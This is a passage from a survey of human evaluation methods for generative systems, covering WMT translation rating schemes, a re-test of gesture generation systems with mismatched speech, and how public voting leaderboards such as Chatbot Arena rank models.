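| Error span annotation (ESA) | 2024–2025 | mark each error as minor or major, then give a score from 0 to 100 |
| Contrastive ESA | 2026 | do the same for several translations side by side |

MQM gives the most detail, but it requires experts. ESA is cheaper because raters do not have to classify errors, but it can fail to distinguish between good systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) examined a sample of WMT's ESA ratings for eight systems and counted clusters, or groups of systems whose scores do not differ significantly. On one set of translations, WMT's ratings put seven of the eight systems in the same cluster.

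New ESA ratings of the same translations separated the systems into six clusters, and the paper's new method separated them into seven. On a second set, WMT's ratings gave four clusters, the new ESA ratings five and the new method eight. The first result suggests that the raters and their instructions can matter more than the name of the method, while the second favors the new method. More clusters do not prove that a ranking is better, because raters who share a bias can also separate systems reliably.

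### Side-by-side ratings in 2026

The organizers of the latest WMT round, held in 2026, published their findings in October under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", as listed in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models. "Contrastive" refers to the side-by-side ratings, and "dynamic" to how the organizers decide which systems get more of them.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side method before the round. Raters see a source document with several translations, mark the errors in each and then score each in steps of five points. Written descriptions define the score ranges; for example, 65 to 80 means a translation needs only light proofreading. Raters can correct earlier scores.

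The test used English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and one professional translator. When raters saw three translations at a time instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17. Much of the time saving probably comes from reading the source text only once.

The same two systems took the top two places whether raters saw one, two, three or four translations at once, and another two always took the bottom two. The places in between were less stable. The human translator came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

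The scores changed much more. When raters saw two translations at a time instead of one, the average score of the ten systems rose from 72.9 to 79.7, and the weakest system gained almost 11 points. Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation scored slightly lower when a better one was on the screen. They consider this bias too small to matter in practice, but the same kind of effect shifts scores between listening tests. A score on a described scale from 0 to 100 still depends on how the translations are shown to raters.

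### Where to spend the ratings

Ratings are expensive, so a challenge with many entries can collect only a limited number for each. In pairwise tests, organizers can skip pairs whose result earlier votes already suggest, as the algorithm from the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 does.

WMT's raters give scores rather than pairwise votes, so its organizers can decide how much effort to spend on each system rather than on each pair. In its plan for the 2026 round, WMT (2026) promised that people would rate all entries except obviously broken ones, with "dynamic sampling" to make this affordable. The plan doesn't give a formula for the sampling, but several of the organizers analyze such formulas in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026).

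In one of their methods, every system first gets a few ratings. After that, the chance that a system gets the next rating is proportional to 1/r, where r is its current rank. With n systems, the system in place r receives this share of the ratings:

share = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With 20 systems, the sum is about 3.60. The leader gets 28% of the ratings, the tenth system 2.8% and the last 1.4%, instead of the 5% each would get with equal shares. If we ignore the initial ratings, the standard error of the leader's average is less than half what it would be with equal shares, while that of the last system is almost double. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this allocation is the best one if mistakes are given a particular weighting that counts those near the top most, and if scores are equally noisy for all systems. They acknowledge that the second condition does not hold in practice.

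Unequal sampling creates a further difficulty, because the systems no longer have ratings for the same texts. If the leader's extra texts are hard ones, its average will drop for that reason alone. The paper's solution is to estimate two numbers at once, the quality of each system and the difficulty of each text:

score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + noise

A program estimates each system's quality and each text's difficulty from the existing ratings, uses these estimates to fill in the missing scores, and averages every system over the same texts. This assumes that a hard text is equally hard for every system, so it fails if, for example, one system handles slang well and the others do not.

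A method of this kind is good at finding the best few systems for a language pair but weaker at ordering the rest. That suits users who want the best translator. However, a team that moves from fifteenth to twelfth place may learn very little about whether its system has improved.

### Thirteenth or twentieth

After collecting all the ratings, organizers still have to turn them into a ranking, and *In the Blind* (2026) shows how much this step can matter. The paper presents a set of translations made by choosing the most promising candidate from several AI models. WMT rated this set as one of 48 systems in 2026, and the paper analyzes the ratings WMT released before its official findings.

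Raters scored 44 systems across the 16 language pairs in which the set appeared. The set scores 75.8 and ranks thirteenth if every passage counts equally, but scores 67.4 and ranks twentieth if every document does. The rank changes because a software document could contain as many as 37 rated passages, while a speech transcript counted as one. Speech, where the set did worst, supplied 20% of its passages but 66% of its documents.

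The choice between ranking by passage and ranking by document affected other entries too. Translations that people made by correcting machine output came eighth by passage and second by document. Professional translation from scratch came first both ways, although only six of the 16 language pairs included any human translation.

Neither method of averaging is wrong, since a software company might care about the average passage and a film archive about the average document. But WMT did not specify in the released data which one it would use for its official scores. *In the Blind* also treats the overall ranking as only descriptive, because raters had judged different subsets of texts for different systems. To compare two systems more closely, it uses only texts that both had translated and raters had scored. Readers can compare two WMT entries the same way, since the ratings are public.

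### Links between editions

In the comparison graph, a challenge connects its entries to each other but not to those from other years. GENEA changed its recordings and which parts of the body were visible after 2020. WMT uses new documents every year, partly because a language model may have seen the old ones during training, and it has also changed its scale. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an automatic judge of translation quality that took part in a WMT side event. According to the paper, nobody could know in advance how the new side-by-side ratings would differ from earlier ones, so the judge's makers tried to make it work well wherever raters set the boundary between faulty and error-free translations.

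Blizzard's organizers tried to make results comparable across years. In 2009 they included three systems from earlier rounds as benchmarks, set up in the same or nearly the same way as in 2005, 2006 and 2007. King and Karaiskos warned readers not to compare absolute scores across years, but thought a system's rank relative to the benchmarks might be comparable.

Such a rank is a coarse measurement, because three benchmarks divide a ranking into only four bands, from above all three to below all three. If a 2008 entry and a 2009 entry both beat the same two benchmarks and lose to the third, their order remains unknown. As systems improve, most end up in the top band, and the benchmarks become weak baselines. The benchmarks also have to be rebuilt for each year's voice, so they use the same method but are not exactly the same system. This was less of a problem for English in 2009, because Blizzard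 had used the same recordings in 2008.

The organizers also had teams synthesize the complete 2007 and 2008 test sets, even though the 2009 listening test needed only some of the sentences. They wanted to keep the speech for later research. Researchers can use it to play listeners the same sentence synthesized by a 2008 system and a 2009 system, and so compare the two directly, without a benchmark.

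The largest attempt to compare systems across separate listening tests was Cooper and Yamagishi's 2021 test, which used clips mostly from six Blizzard Challenges and three Voice Conversion Challenges. To make the clips comparable, they equalized the loudness and reduced all the clips to the same sampling rate. Using a single sampling rate removed a technical difference, but it may also have removed an advantage that some newer systems had in the highest frequencies.

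Systems within each old challenge largely kept their order in the test, but the test also showed how quickly a challenge edition can become outdated. Four of the five highest-scoring synthetic systems came from ESPnet, an open toolkit, and only one came from a challenge. The most recent Blizzard round in the test was from 2016, so this result reflects the age of the entries more than the quality of Blizzard's participants.

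Blizzard, GENEA and WMT have all published outputs and ratings. Later researchers can show the old outputs to new raters, so a challenge remains useful after its ranking is out of date.

### Rushed entries and missing rivals

The ranking covers only the systems that teams submitted in time. Sixteen teams signed up for GENEA 2020 and five finished. Of the eleven that dropped out, one told the organizers it lacked staff and another said its results were not good enough. The rest gave no reason related to the data or the task. If weak systems drop out more often, the average entry will look better than the average attempt, but comparisons among the remaining entries are still fair.

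A more serious objection is that six weeks is a short time to adapt a system to new recordings, especially when researchers have to tune it by eye. The common deadline is fair to teams, but a simple method that works at once may beat one that would be better after months of adjustment. This matters less at WMT, where teams can enter models they have been building all year. In 2026 they had two weeks to translate the test set, but they had known most of the details since February.

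Developers of leading systems may also choose not to enter, because they can publish without a challenge and have more to lose from a poor result than developers of unknown systems. WMT reduces this problem by collecting translations from language models and online services itself. GENEA could not have done the same with gesture systems that had no public code. Even WMT planned to include fewer proprietary models in 2026, to concentrate on models anyone can download.

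A company that enters may not submit its best version. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the AI company Cohere. Cohere submitted the basic model without an optional procedure in which the model revises its translations step by step. In the paper's own automatic evaluation on the WMT26 test, the procedure would have raised the score slightly, from 83.6 to 84.4. The paper also discloses that its lead author is an organizer of WMT. That need not have affected the ratings, but it is a reason for organizers to publish the raw data, as WMT does.

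Finally, new models are released while people are still rating older ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the strongest systems in the WMT ratings from summer 2026. By November, *Hy-MT3* was already citing documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone choosing between the newer models would have to wait for the next edition of WMT or run their own study.

### Protocols for separate studies

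A common protocol is meant to keep some of the advantages of a challenge without the deadline, by having researchers follow the same procedure whenever their system is ready. Three well-known proposals differ mainly in who does the rating.

GENIE, which Khashabi and colleagues introduced in 2021, centralized the human rating of generated text. Researchers uploaded their system's outputs for a fixed test set, and software sent them to paid crowdworkers with the same instructions each time. The results appeared on a public leaderboard. GENIE covered translation, summarization, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, and by 2022 it had ranked 50 submissions from 10 research groups.

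This protocol standardizes the inputs, the question, the response scale, the method of averaging and the checks for careless raters, but the pool of raters still changes from month to month. The team collected repeat ratings on three different days for only one model, so the results show little about whether two similar systems would keep their order if one were rated a year after the other.

A leaderboard like GENIE also needs someone to maintain the software and pay the raters indefinitely. GENIE has not become the usual way to evaluate text. Many of the recent papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed do not report their instructions or recruitment platform, which a shared service would have recorded for every submission.

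In 2023, Otani and colleagues proposed a protocol for evaluating text-to-image systems that doesn't need a central organization to run it. Raters give each picture two scores from 1 to 5, one for how realistic it looks and one for how well it matches the prompt. Researchers using the protocol recruit their own raters, use published materials for the rating task, and report the details on a standard template. Anyone can apply the protocol to any set of prompts.

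Because the protocol leaves these choices open, two groups can follow it faithfully with different prompts, baselines and raters, and their average scores will not be comparable. The protocol makes a study easier to check and repeat, which is what Otani and colleagues mainly wanted. They piloted it with crowdworkers, but one team's pilot cannot show whether a second team would get the same ranking. The protocol also didn't settle how to rate generated images, and Wiles and colleagues were still comparing rating formats a year later.

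ImagenHub, also from 2023, comes closest to a challenge without entrants. Ku and colleagues ran about 30 image generators and editors themselves, on fixed inputs for seven tasks, so no system could stay away if its code or service was available. They then trained raters to judge each picture on two questions. Semantic consistency is how well the picture follows the prompt and other inputs, and perceptual quality is how natural and free of visible errors it is. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the overall score is

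overall = √(consistency × quality)

An edited photo that follows the instruction perfectly but is badly distorted gets 1 for consistency and 0 for quality. Multiplying these scores gives 0 overall, while averaging them would give 0.5, the same as for a photo that is mediocre in both respects. Multiplying suits users who need a picture that is both correct and presentable, but it would suit an artist looking for rough ideas less well.

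The raters agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, exceeded 0.4 for 76% of the systems. That is probably enough to separate good editing systems from poor ones over many pictures. But each scale has only three steps, so two strong systems can easily end up with nearly the same score.

ImagenHub's procedure depends on trained raters, and researchers who apply it later have to train their own. If they compare their new score with one from 2023, they are again comparing averages from separate studies. It is better to run the older systems again, using the published code and inputs, and have the new raters judge all the pictures together. The laboratory that built ImagenHub later used the code to run image generators for a public voting site, which can add new systems at any time.

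## Six gesture systems tested again under one protocol

Few of the gesture systems published at leading graphics and vision conferences ever entered a GENEA Challenge. Nagy and colleagues therefore invited the developers of published systems to a common test, in which people rated six systems under one protocol. The April 2026 version of the paper compares the results with the developers' original claims. Each original study had found that its system's motion looked almost as real as recordings of people.

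The test also deals with a problem that shared data and shared raters do not solve, which is that raters may confuse two qualities.

### How natural motion passes for fitting motion

Gesture researchers usually ask raters whether the motion looks real and whether it fits the speech. In most studies, raters see the same kind of video for both questions. Kucherenko and colleagues did this in the 2020 GENEA Challenge, but they also included videos that paired the speech with a real person's movements from another part of the recordings. Nagy and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that raters scored these mismatched videos higher for fit than the output of any synthetic system, although raters judging only the fit would have given them low scores.

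Kucherenko (2023), in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, reexamined the 2020 ratings and found a correlation of more than 0.5 between clips' average scores for realism and fit, even though raters were told to ignore how human-like the motion looked when judging fit. The correlation alone would be weak evidence that raters confused the two, because a good system could be good at both. The videos with unrelated human motion are stronger evidence, since any fit in them was accidental.

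Nagy and colleagues describe a related experiment by Saund and Marsella. People watched silent clips of a speaker's gestures and judged how well the gestures matched the meaning of a written transcript, and how energetic the speaker looked. The real gestures did not score significantly better on meaning than gestures picked at random from the same dataset, but ratings for meaning rose strongly with how energetic the speaker looked.

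A system can therefore score well on fit to the speech by producing natural or lively motion that is unrelated to what is said. None of the 26 papers in the survey by Nagy and colleagues controlled for this effect, and researchers still ask raters directly about fit. In the *GestureFAR* study, raters scored the same videos for realness, synchrony with the speech and smoothness, and the new system came first on all three. The system may be better in all three ways, or raters may have given their overall impression three times. In their MIBURI study, Mughal and Dabral, who took part in the common test, also asked raters directly about fit.

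### Swapping the motion or the sound

The GENEA Challenges of 2022 and 2023 used mismatching to avoid most of this problem. A rater sees two videos from the same system, one with motion matched to its speech and one with motion taken from different speech, and says which fits better. If the system's motion depends on the speech in a way people can notice, raters should choose the matched video more than half the time. If the motion is unrelated to the speech, they should choose it about half the time, however good the motion looks.

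In those two challenges, both videos had the same speech but different motion from the same system. One motion could still look better than the other, and Kucherenko found that such differences explained a significant part of raters' choices. These differences pull scores toward 50%. For example, raters who attend to the fit might choose the true pairing 80% of the time, while 40% of all votes go to the better-looking motion. If the better-looking motion is the true pairing half the time, the system scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

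Nagy and colleagues swapped the speech instead. Both videos show the same motion, one with its original speech and the other with a different sentence by the same speaker, so the look of the motion cannot favor either video. Each sentence appears equally often in matched and mismatched pairs, in case raters prefer some sentences to others.

This removes the bias but does not make the two qualities completely independent. Raters will have trouble choosing the right speech if the motion is too jerky for them to recognize the gestures.

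### How the test worked

The test used BEAT2, the most common dataset in the survey. The original developers retrained their systems on it where necessary. They submitted five outputs for every recording, each from a different random start, so they could not submit only their best attempt.

Nagy and colleagues selected 108 clips from the test recordings, all complete sentences lasting 7 to 12 seconds. Shorter clips too often contained no gestures, and longer ones were hard to watch attentively. They left out sentences where the human recording had major visible errors, such as flickering, but did not filter by the quality of the systems' output, which gave the human recordings a small advantage.

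Every clip showed the same type of virtual figure, with a white mask over its face because BEAT2 has no gaze data and inaccurate lip movements. The clips cut the figure off at about the knees, because raters notice sliding feet and might have judged little else. This may have kept HoloGest, one of the six systems, from getting full credit, since its developers designed it partly to reduce sliding.

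336 people judged realism and 311 judged fit. They lived in six English-speaking countries, spoke English as their first language and saw 25 pairs of videos each. They also received four attention checks, which were instructions to choose a particular answer, and the team excluded anyone who missed one. In the study of fit, a synthetic voice gave two of these instructions, which would catch people watching without sound.

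To judge realism, raters watched two silent videos from different sources and chose the one whose character gestured more like a real person. They could mark a clear preference, a slight preference, or a tie. A clear preference counted as two wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side, so the win rates reflect both how many raters preferred a video and how strongly. The fit study used the same answers and weights, but compared each system's output only with mismatched output from the same system.

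The two studies produced about 16,000 votes. The researchers converted the realism votes into Elo ratings. They stopped testing a pair of systems once the difference was clear, which saved money but left the ratings of the weakest systems less precise.

### Realism: four claims hold up

The table compares each system's earlier result with its new rating. The last column converts the new ratings into expected win rates over human motion.

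| System | Earlier result against human motion | New rating | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion | – | 1133 | – |
| ConvoFusion | preferred 43–47% of the time | 1102 | 46% |
| RAG-Gesture | preferred 43–47% of the time | 1088 | 44% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 against 4.61 out of 5 | 1084 | 43% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | no significant difference | 1070 | 41% |
| AMUSE | preferred or tied 49% of the time | 824 | 14% |
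| DiffuseStyleGesture | about 4.1 against 4.2 out of 5 | 701 | 8% |

For ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, the old and new win rates are almost the same. HoloGest's average scores can't be converted exactly into a win rate, but they also suggested that its motion was slightly less convincing than a real person's. The claim for Semantic Gesticulator is also compatible with the new result. A study needs about 240 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 41%, so a smaller study could easily find no significant difference.

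The new tests did not support the claims for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture. When raters explained their choices in comparisons with human motion, they mentioned glitches and physically impossible movements disproportionately often for these two systems. DiffuseStyleGesture had already scored below HoloGest in HoloGest's original evaluation, averaging 3.70 for human-likeness against HoloGest's 4.47. The new ratings put them in the same order, with HoloGest expected to beat DiffuseStyleGesture 90% of the time.

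Nagy and colleagues conclude that BEAT2 is "saturated" for realism, meaning that it no longer separates the leading systems well. ConvoFusion, the best of the four leading systems, is expected to beat Semantic Gesticulator, the lowest-ranked of them, only 55% of the time. This does not show that any of them moves just like a person, because the recordings in BEAT2 contain capture errors and awkward finger poses, and raters saw neither the face nor the feet.

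### Fit to speech: most claims do not

For fit, the new score is the weighted share of votes for the true pairing, so 50% is chance.

| System | Earlier result against human motion | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion | – | about 74% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | about 4.1 against 4.2 out of 5 | about 60% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 against 4.61 out of 5 | about 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | semantic accuracy of 0.41 against 0.37 | about 57% |
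| AMUSE | won 35%, lost 52%, tied 12% | near 50% |
| ConvoFusion | 2.97 against 3.53 out of 5 | near 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | preferred 44.6% of the time | near 50% |

A system would score 60% if raters recognized the right speech in one pair out of five and guessed in the rest. For human motion, the same calculation gives almost half of the pairs. Even the best of the six systems was therefore far below human performance.

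Nagy and colleagues count five of the six earlier results, all except AMUSE's, as close to or better than human motion. That count is generous because it includes ConvoFusion, which originally scored more than half a point below real people. The other four systems had clearly come close to human motion or done better, but none did so in the new test.

The results for HoloGest and DiffuseStyleGesture best illustrate the confound. HoloGest's developers had reported that it scored higher than DiffuseStyleGesture for fit with the speech, 4.47 against 3.91. When motion quality was controlled for, the two systems scored about the same. HoloGest's motion looks far better, which could explain why raters in the original study thought it fit the speech better.

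The systems also ranked differently on realism and fit. DiffuseStyleGesture was last for realism but tied for first on fit, while ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture had the most realistic motion but scored at chance on fit. HoloGest did well on both. A paper that reported only realism would recommend ConvoFusion, and one that reported only fit would recommend DiffuseStyleGesture or HoloGest.

Nagy and colleagues blame the confound for the difference between the old and new results on fit. It probably explains much of the difference, but the raters, the clips, the question and, for most systems, the training data also changed. Raters in the old studies often judged whether generated motion suited the speech as well as human motion did, whereas mismatching tests whether the motion suits its own speech better than other speech. A system could do well on the first question with movements that suit almost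 any speech. To measure the confound alone, researchers would have to ask raters both questions about the same outputs.

### What the developers had to change

Several of the systems differed from their published versions, and Nagy and colleagues list the changes. The most important change was to Semantic Gesticulator, whose published version uses a language model to find gestures that suit the meaning of the words. Its developers removed this component for the test, so the 57% measures only the part that generates gestures from the sound of the speech. That result isn't evidence against the claim that the full system produces meaningful gestures.

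DiffuseStyleGesture's developers originally trained it on another dataset, ZEGGS. Its output did not use BEAT2's body format, and the conversion may have made the motion look worse, so its rating of 701 may reflect the conversion as much as the original system. AMUSE had used BEAT2 from the start, but it generates only the upper body and only 10 seconds at a time. Its developers added motionless legs and blended two outputs for longer clips. HoloGest lost a component that had learned finger movements from outside data.

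ConvoFusion's developers also retrained it with a newer way of representing the speech. Only RAG-Gesture needed no changes to its trained model, which makes its results the easiest to interpret. The new test supported its developers' claim of near-human realism. Its score for fit was at chance, although they had designed it to produce meaningful gestures by looking up suitable examples.

A lack of opportunity to show meaningful gestures probably does not explain RAG-Gesture's result. Although the organizers had not chosen the clips for that purpose, Nagy and colleagues found that about 59% contained at least one complete meaning-bearing gesture in the human recording, far more than such gestures' natural frequency would suggest. Raters may instead have paid most attention to rhythm and timing, which they named as a reason for their choice more often than emphasis, meaning or emotion. A few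 well-chosen gestures may not help much if the rest of the movement is poorly timed with the speech.

The automatic metrics did not reveal the problem. RAG-Gesture came closest to human motion on a standard measure of how well movements coincide with beats in the speech, yet raters gave it the lowest score for fit.

### What a score at chance leaves open

Mismatching measures how specific motion is to its speech, which is not quite the same as how well it suits that speech. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a system whose gestures suit any speech. Raters would have no reason to prefer the true pairing, so the system would score about 50%. Such motion might be good enough for a background character in a game, but not for a virtual teacher who should point at the right moment.

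This also helps explain why human motion scores only 74%. People move at several rhythms at once, and a hand movement that marks the beat of one sentence can happen to suit another. The human score is therefore a better benchmark for systems than 100%.

One dataset is also a narrow basis for judging gesture generation. The speakers in BEAT2 vary in expressiveness, and a system that does badly with them might do well with livelier speakers. The six systems are not a random sample of the field either, because their developers had to agree to take part and prepare an entry.

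### A seventh system matches human motion

After submitting the paper, Nagy and colleagues tested a seventh system and collected more votes on the others, bringing the total to 20,000. The creators of Seamless Interaction, a dataset with thousands of hours of conversation, trained the new system on that dataset and not on BEAT2, so it was tested on unfamiliar recordings. The table shows the updated results with 95% intervals.

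| System | Realism | Fit to speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 1118 (1100–1136) | 73.9% (71–76%) |
| Seamless | 1112 (1094–1130) | 75.1% (71–79%) |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 (1071–1097) | 49.5% (47–52%) |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 (1052–1080) | 49.1% (46–52%) |
| HoloGest | 1064 (1049–1078) | 60.0% (57–63%) |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 (1042–1070) | 57.3% (55–60%) |
| AMUSE | 818 (785–849) | 51.8% (49–55%) |
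| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 (641–723) | 60.9% (58–64%) |

The April paper had concluded that the field still had "very far left to go" on fit, but the Seamless system, a new entry, was level with human motion on both measures. Nagy and colleagues call it a breakthrough but warn that its motion is not perfect, because the BEAT2 recordings it matches are also flawed. The result also does not show that the system's gestures carry the right meaning or emotion, which would need separate tests.

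It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the method rather than the data. BEAT2 contains about 60 hours of motion, and Seamless Interaction more than 4,000. HoloGest and ConvoFusion might also improve a great deal if they were trained on the larger dataset. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a finished system, but a researcher cannot use it to decide which method to build on.

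Every older system's rating fell by 6 to 22 points, and human motion's fell by 15, although the motion was the same as before. The ratings average 1000 across everything in the test, so adding a strong system lowers the others' ratings. The gaps between ratings changed much less. ConvoFusion was 31 points behind human motion before the extension and 34 after.

Small gaps between systems still call for caution. The intervals for ConvoFusion and Semantic Gesticulator, for example, almost overlap. The supplement first describes the realism intervals as based on resampling single votes, but later describes the same method as resampling whole raters. If the researchers resampled single votes, the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because votes by the same person are correlated.

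### Reusing the videos and votes

Nagy and colleagues published the votes, five hours of generated motion, more than 750 finished videos and the program that renders them. Other groups can therefore compare a new system directly with the six older ones without getting those running.

*Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* has already used GENEA's human votes on seven systems to compare automatic measures of how well motion fits speech. The paper's own measure borrows the idea of mismatching by testing whether motion follows its own speech more closely than unrelated speech. Adding mismatched speech to a standard beat metric brought its ranking closer to the human one, and the paper's measure came closer still. But the measure was chosen using the same seven systems, so the agreement may be weaker for new systems.

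*StayStill* (Atxa Landa, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) applied the rating method to idle animation, the small movements of characters who are standing and waiting. Kucherenko worked on both projects, so the method's adoption here was only partly independent. The study's neural network and a simple method that blends smoothly between poses both received a rating of 1084. ConvoFusion's updated rating is also 1084, but this is a coincidence because no votes connect the two sets of systems.

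### The GENEA Leaderboard in late 2026

The common test was the starting point for the GENEA Leaderboard, which Nagy and colleagues had announced in 2024. Unlike a challenge, which ends after producing one ranking, the leaderboard is supposed to accept systems at any time and keep adding votes. Elo ratings suit this plan because a new system does not have to be compared with every older one. Mismatching scores require no comparison with other systems, so the organizers can measure fit for one new system at a time.

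The organizers planned to pay for the evaluations themselves. To limit the cost, they intended to turn away systems that would clearly rank in the bottom half, with exceptions for unusual ones, such as those that work in real time. This would save votes for comparisons between closely matched systems, but a system could then be missing from the list either because it was too weak or because nobody had submitted it.

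The leaderboard's exact start date is unclear. GENEA, the research initiative behind the project, gave both March and June 2025 as planned launch dates. GENEA's *About the Leaderboard* describes it as upcoming and says that, once it is running, results will be free and arrive within two to four weeks of a submission. By May 2026, Yoon (2026), in *[CFP] GENEA Challenge @ ECCV 2026*, was calling it an "ongoing" living leaderboard. The ranking published with the 20,000 votes covers seven systems.

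In the message, Yoon invited teams to a fourth GENEA Challenge, whose entries would also go on the leaderboard. The Interactive Social Avatars workshop in Malmö scheduled the challenge presentations for September 2026. Developers could enter systems they had already published, with a one-page description of any changes, which makes it easier to include leading systems. The organisers planned to measure realism and fit again, with optional tests of whether a gesture suits a particular word and whether the character responds to its conversation partner. Participants were due to receive their results in July.

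The new challenge uses Seamless Interaction instead of BEAT2, and Yoon announced a separate leaderboard for it. Its richer recordings should make it easier to tell good systems apart, which is hard on BEAT2 now that realism is saturated there. But results on the two leaderboards could be compared reliably only if the same system appeared on both without retraining.

Some newer systems fit neither format. *DuoFlow* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a system that generates voice and movement together from a written description. The leaderboard requires motion for existing recordings, so it cannot test whether a system gives its character a suitable voice.

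MIBURI, DuoGesture and RoboGesture are not among the seven systems in the published ranking. RoboGesture would be difficult to add because it controls a robot. MIBURI and DuoGesture already use BEAT2, so they could generate motion for the 108 clips, as long as those recordings were not in their training data. Raters could then compare the two systems directly on realism, and mismatched speech could be used to test how well each system's motion fits what is said.

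## Public voting leaderboards

The organizers of the GENEA Leaderboard recruit and pay their raters. A public voting site instead lets anyone use generative models for free and asks them which of two outputs they prefer. The best-known site, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, to compare language models. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena's text leaderboard showed about 5.8 million votes on 339 models on April 11, 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026).

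### From a prompt to a rank

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the basic procedure:

1. A visitor types any prompt they like.
2. Two models answer it side by side, without their names.
3. The visitor votes for one answer, for "tie" or for "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model is clearly better. The names appear only after the vote.
4. The site chooses two models for the next visitor.
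5. A program fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives every model one rating.
6. The program calculates an interval around each rating.

For step 4, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues proposed favoring the pairs about which one more vote would reveal most. If V is the variance of a pair's results and n is the number of votes so far, the chance of choosing that pair is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

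If the variances were equal, this rule would select a pair with 100 votes about 32 times as often as a pair with 1,000. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that the live site followed it. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives publicly available models roughly equal chances of being selected, with adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

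The program weights the votes in step 5 because voters compare some pairs of models more often than others. If they compare one pair twice as often as another, each vote on that pair counts half as much. The weights keep a model's rating from depending mostly on the few opponents it was compared with most often. This matters because the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences imperfectly; if it described them perfectly, the weights would hardly affect the ratings.

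The site originally used bootstrapping for step 6, resampling the votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched to a formula in July 2025 because the formula gives nearly the same intervals much faster.

The site can rate a new model without comparing it with every rival. Suppose the new model gets 400 votes against each of three models rated 1500, 1450 and 1400, and wins 50%, 57% and 64% of them. All three results fit a rating of 1500, so the new model should win 76% of votes against a model rated 1300, even though no visitor has compared the two. This saves many votes, because the 339 models form 57,291 pairs, and 5.8 million votes spread evenly would give each pair only about 100.

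The 95% interval around a rating is roughly ±681/√n points for a model with n votes, if its contests are close and its opponents' ratings are already precise. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes. The interval is about ±22 points at 1,000 votes and about ±7 at 10,000.

Arena also shows a rank spread next to each model's position. The best rank in the spread is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the lower end of this model's interval. If six models are clearly ahead and another nine might be, the spread runs from 7 to 16.

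### What a common site repairs

A public voting leaderboard avoids most of the problems with comparing results from separate papers. Both models in a vote answer the same prompt, and all voters answer the same question on the same page. The operator chooses the opponents, so developers cannot pick a weak baseline. Because the site keeps pairing old models with new ones, developers can add a model at any time, whereas a shared challenge like WMT has a deadline.

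Arena also distinguishes between versions of a system better than most papers do. It lists the same language model separately for different amounts of reasoning, and in September 2025 it had separate entries for the image generator Seedream 4 running on different companies' servers.

The large number of voters also improves precision. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, or fewer than three each on average. Correlated votes by the same person therefore matter much less here than in a study with three raters, unless a small group casts a large share of the votes.

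### Who votes, and on what

Visitors decide whether to vote and choose their own prompts, so the ranking reflects the average preference of these voters on these prompts. Singh and colleagues write that software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and they cite an analysis of 33,000 prompts, of which dozens were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer. At the time of their study, the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents.

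A rank is therefore good evidence about which model a typical visitor will like. It is weaker evidence for a law firm that wants to summarize contracts, because few votes may concern that kind of work. Arena offers separate rankings for fields such as law and medicine and for expert-level prompts, but these use fewer votes. Expert prompts made up 5.5% of all prompts in November 2025, so a model with 10,000 votes would have about 550 on such prompts. Its interval would be about ±29 points in the expert ranking, compared with about ±7 in the overall ranking.

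Visitors may also vote for a wrong answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, cites a winning answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. It also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Random voting would produce about that much disagreement if every vote picked one of two answers, so the figure is hard to reconcile with the finding by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues that votes agreed well with experts' judgments. Surge AI may have checked unusually difficult or evenly matched cases. It also competes with the leaderboard's operator to sell human judgments to AI developers.

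Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens while people work with them, such as whether a user downloads the resulting file or has to correct the agent. This method doesn't require votes, but the scores depend on how these signals are defined. When Arena changed how it scored agents' use of the command line in October 2026, many models' scores shifted although the models had not changed.

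### Length and formatting

A longer answer with headings and bullet points can look more thorough than a short one that is equally good. Arena's developers try to separate style from substance by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + β × (A's style − B's style)

Here "style" is a measurable feature such as length, and β is its effect on votes. The program estimates β together with the models' strengths. This works because each model's answers vary in length, so the votes show whether the same model wins more often when its answer is the longer one.

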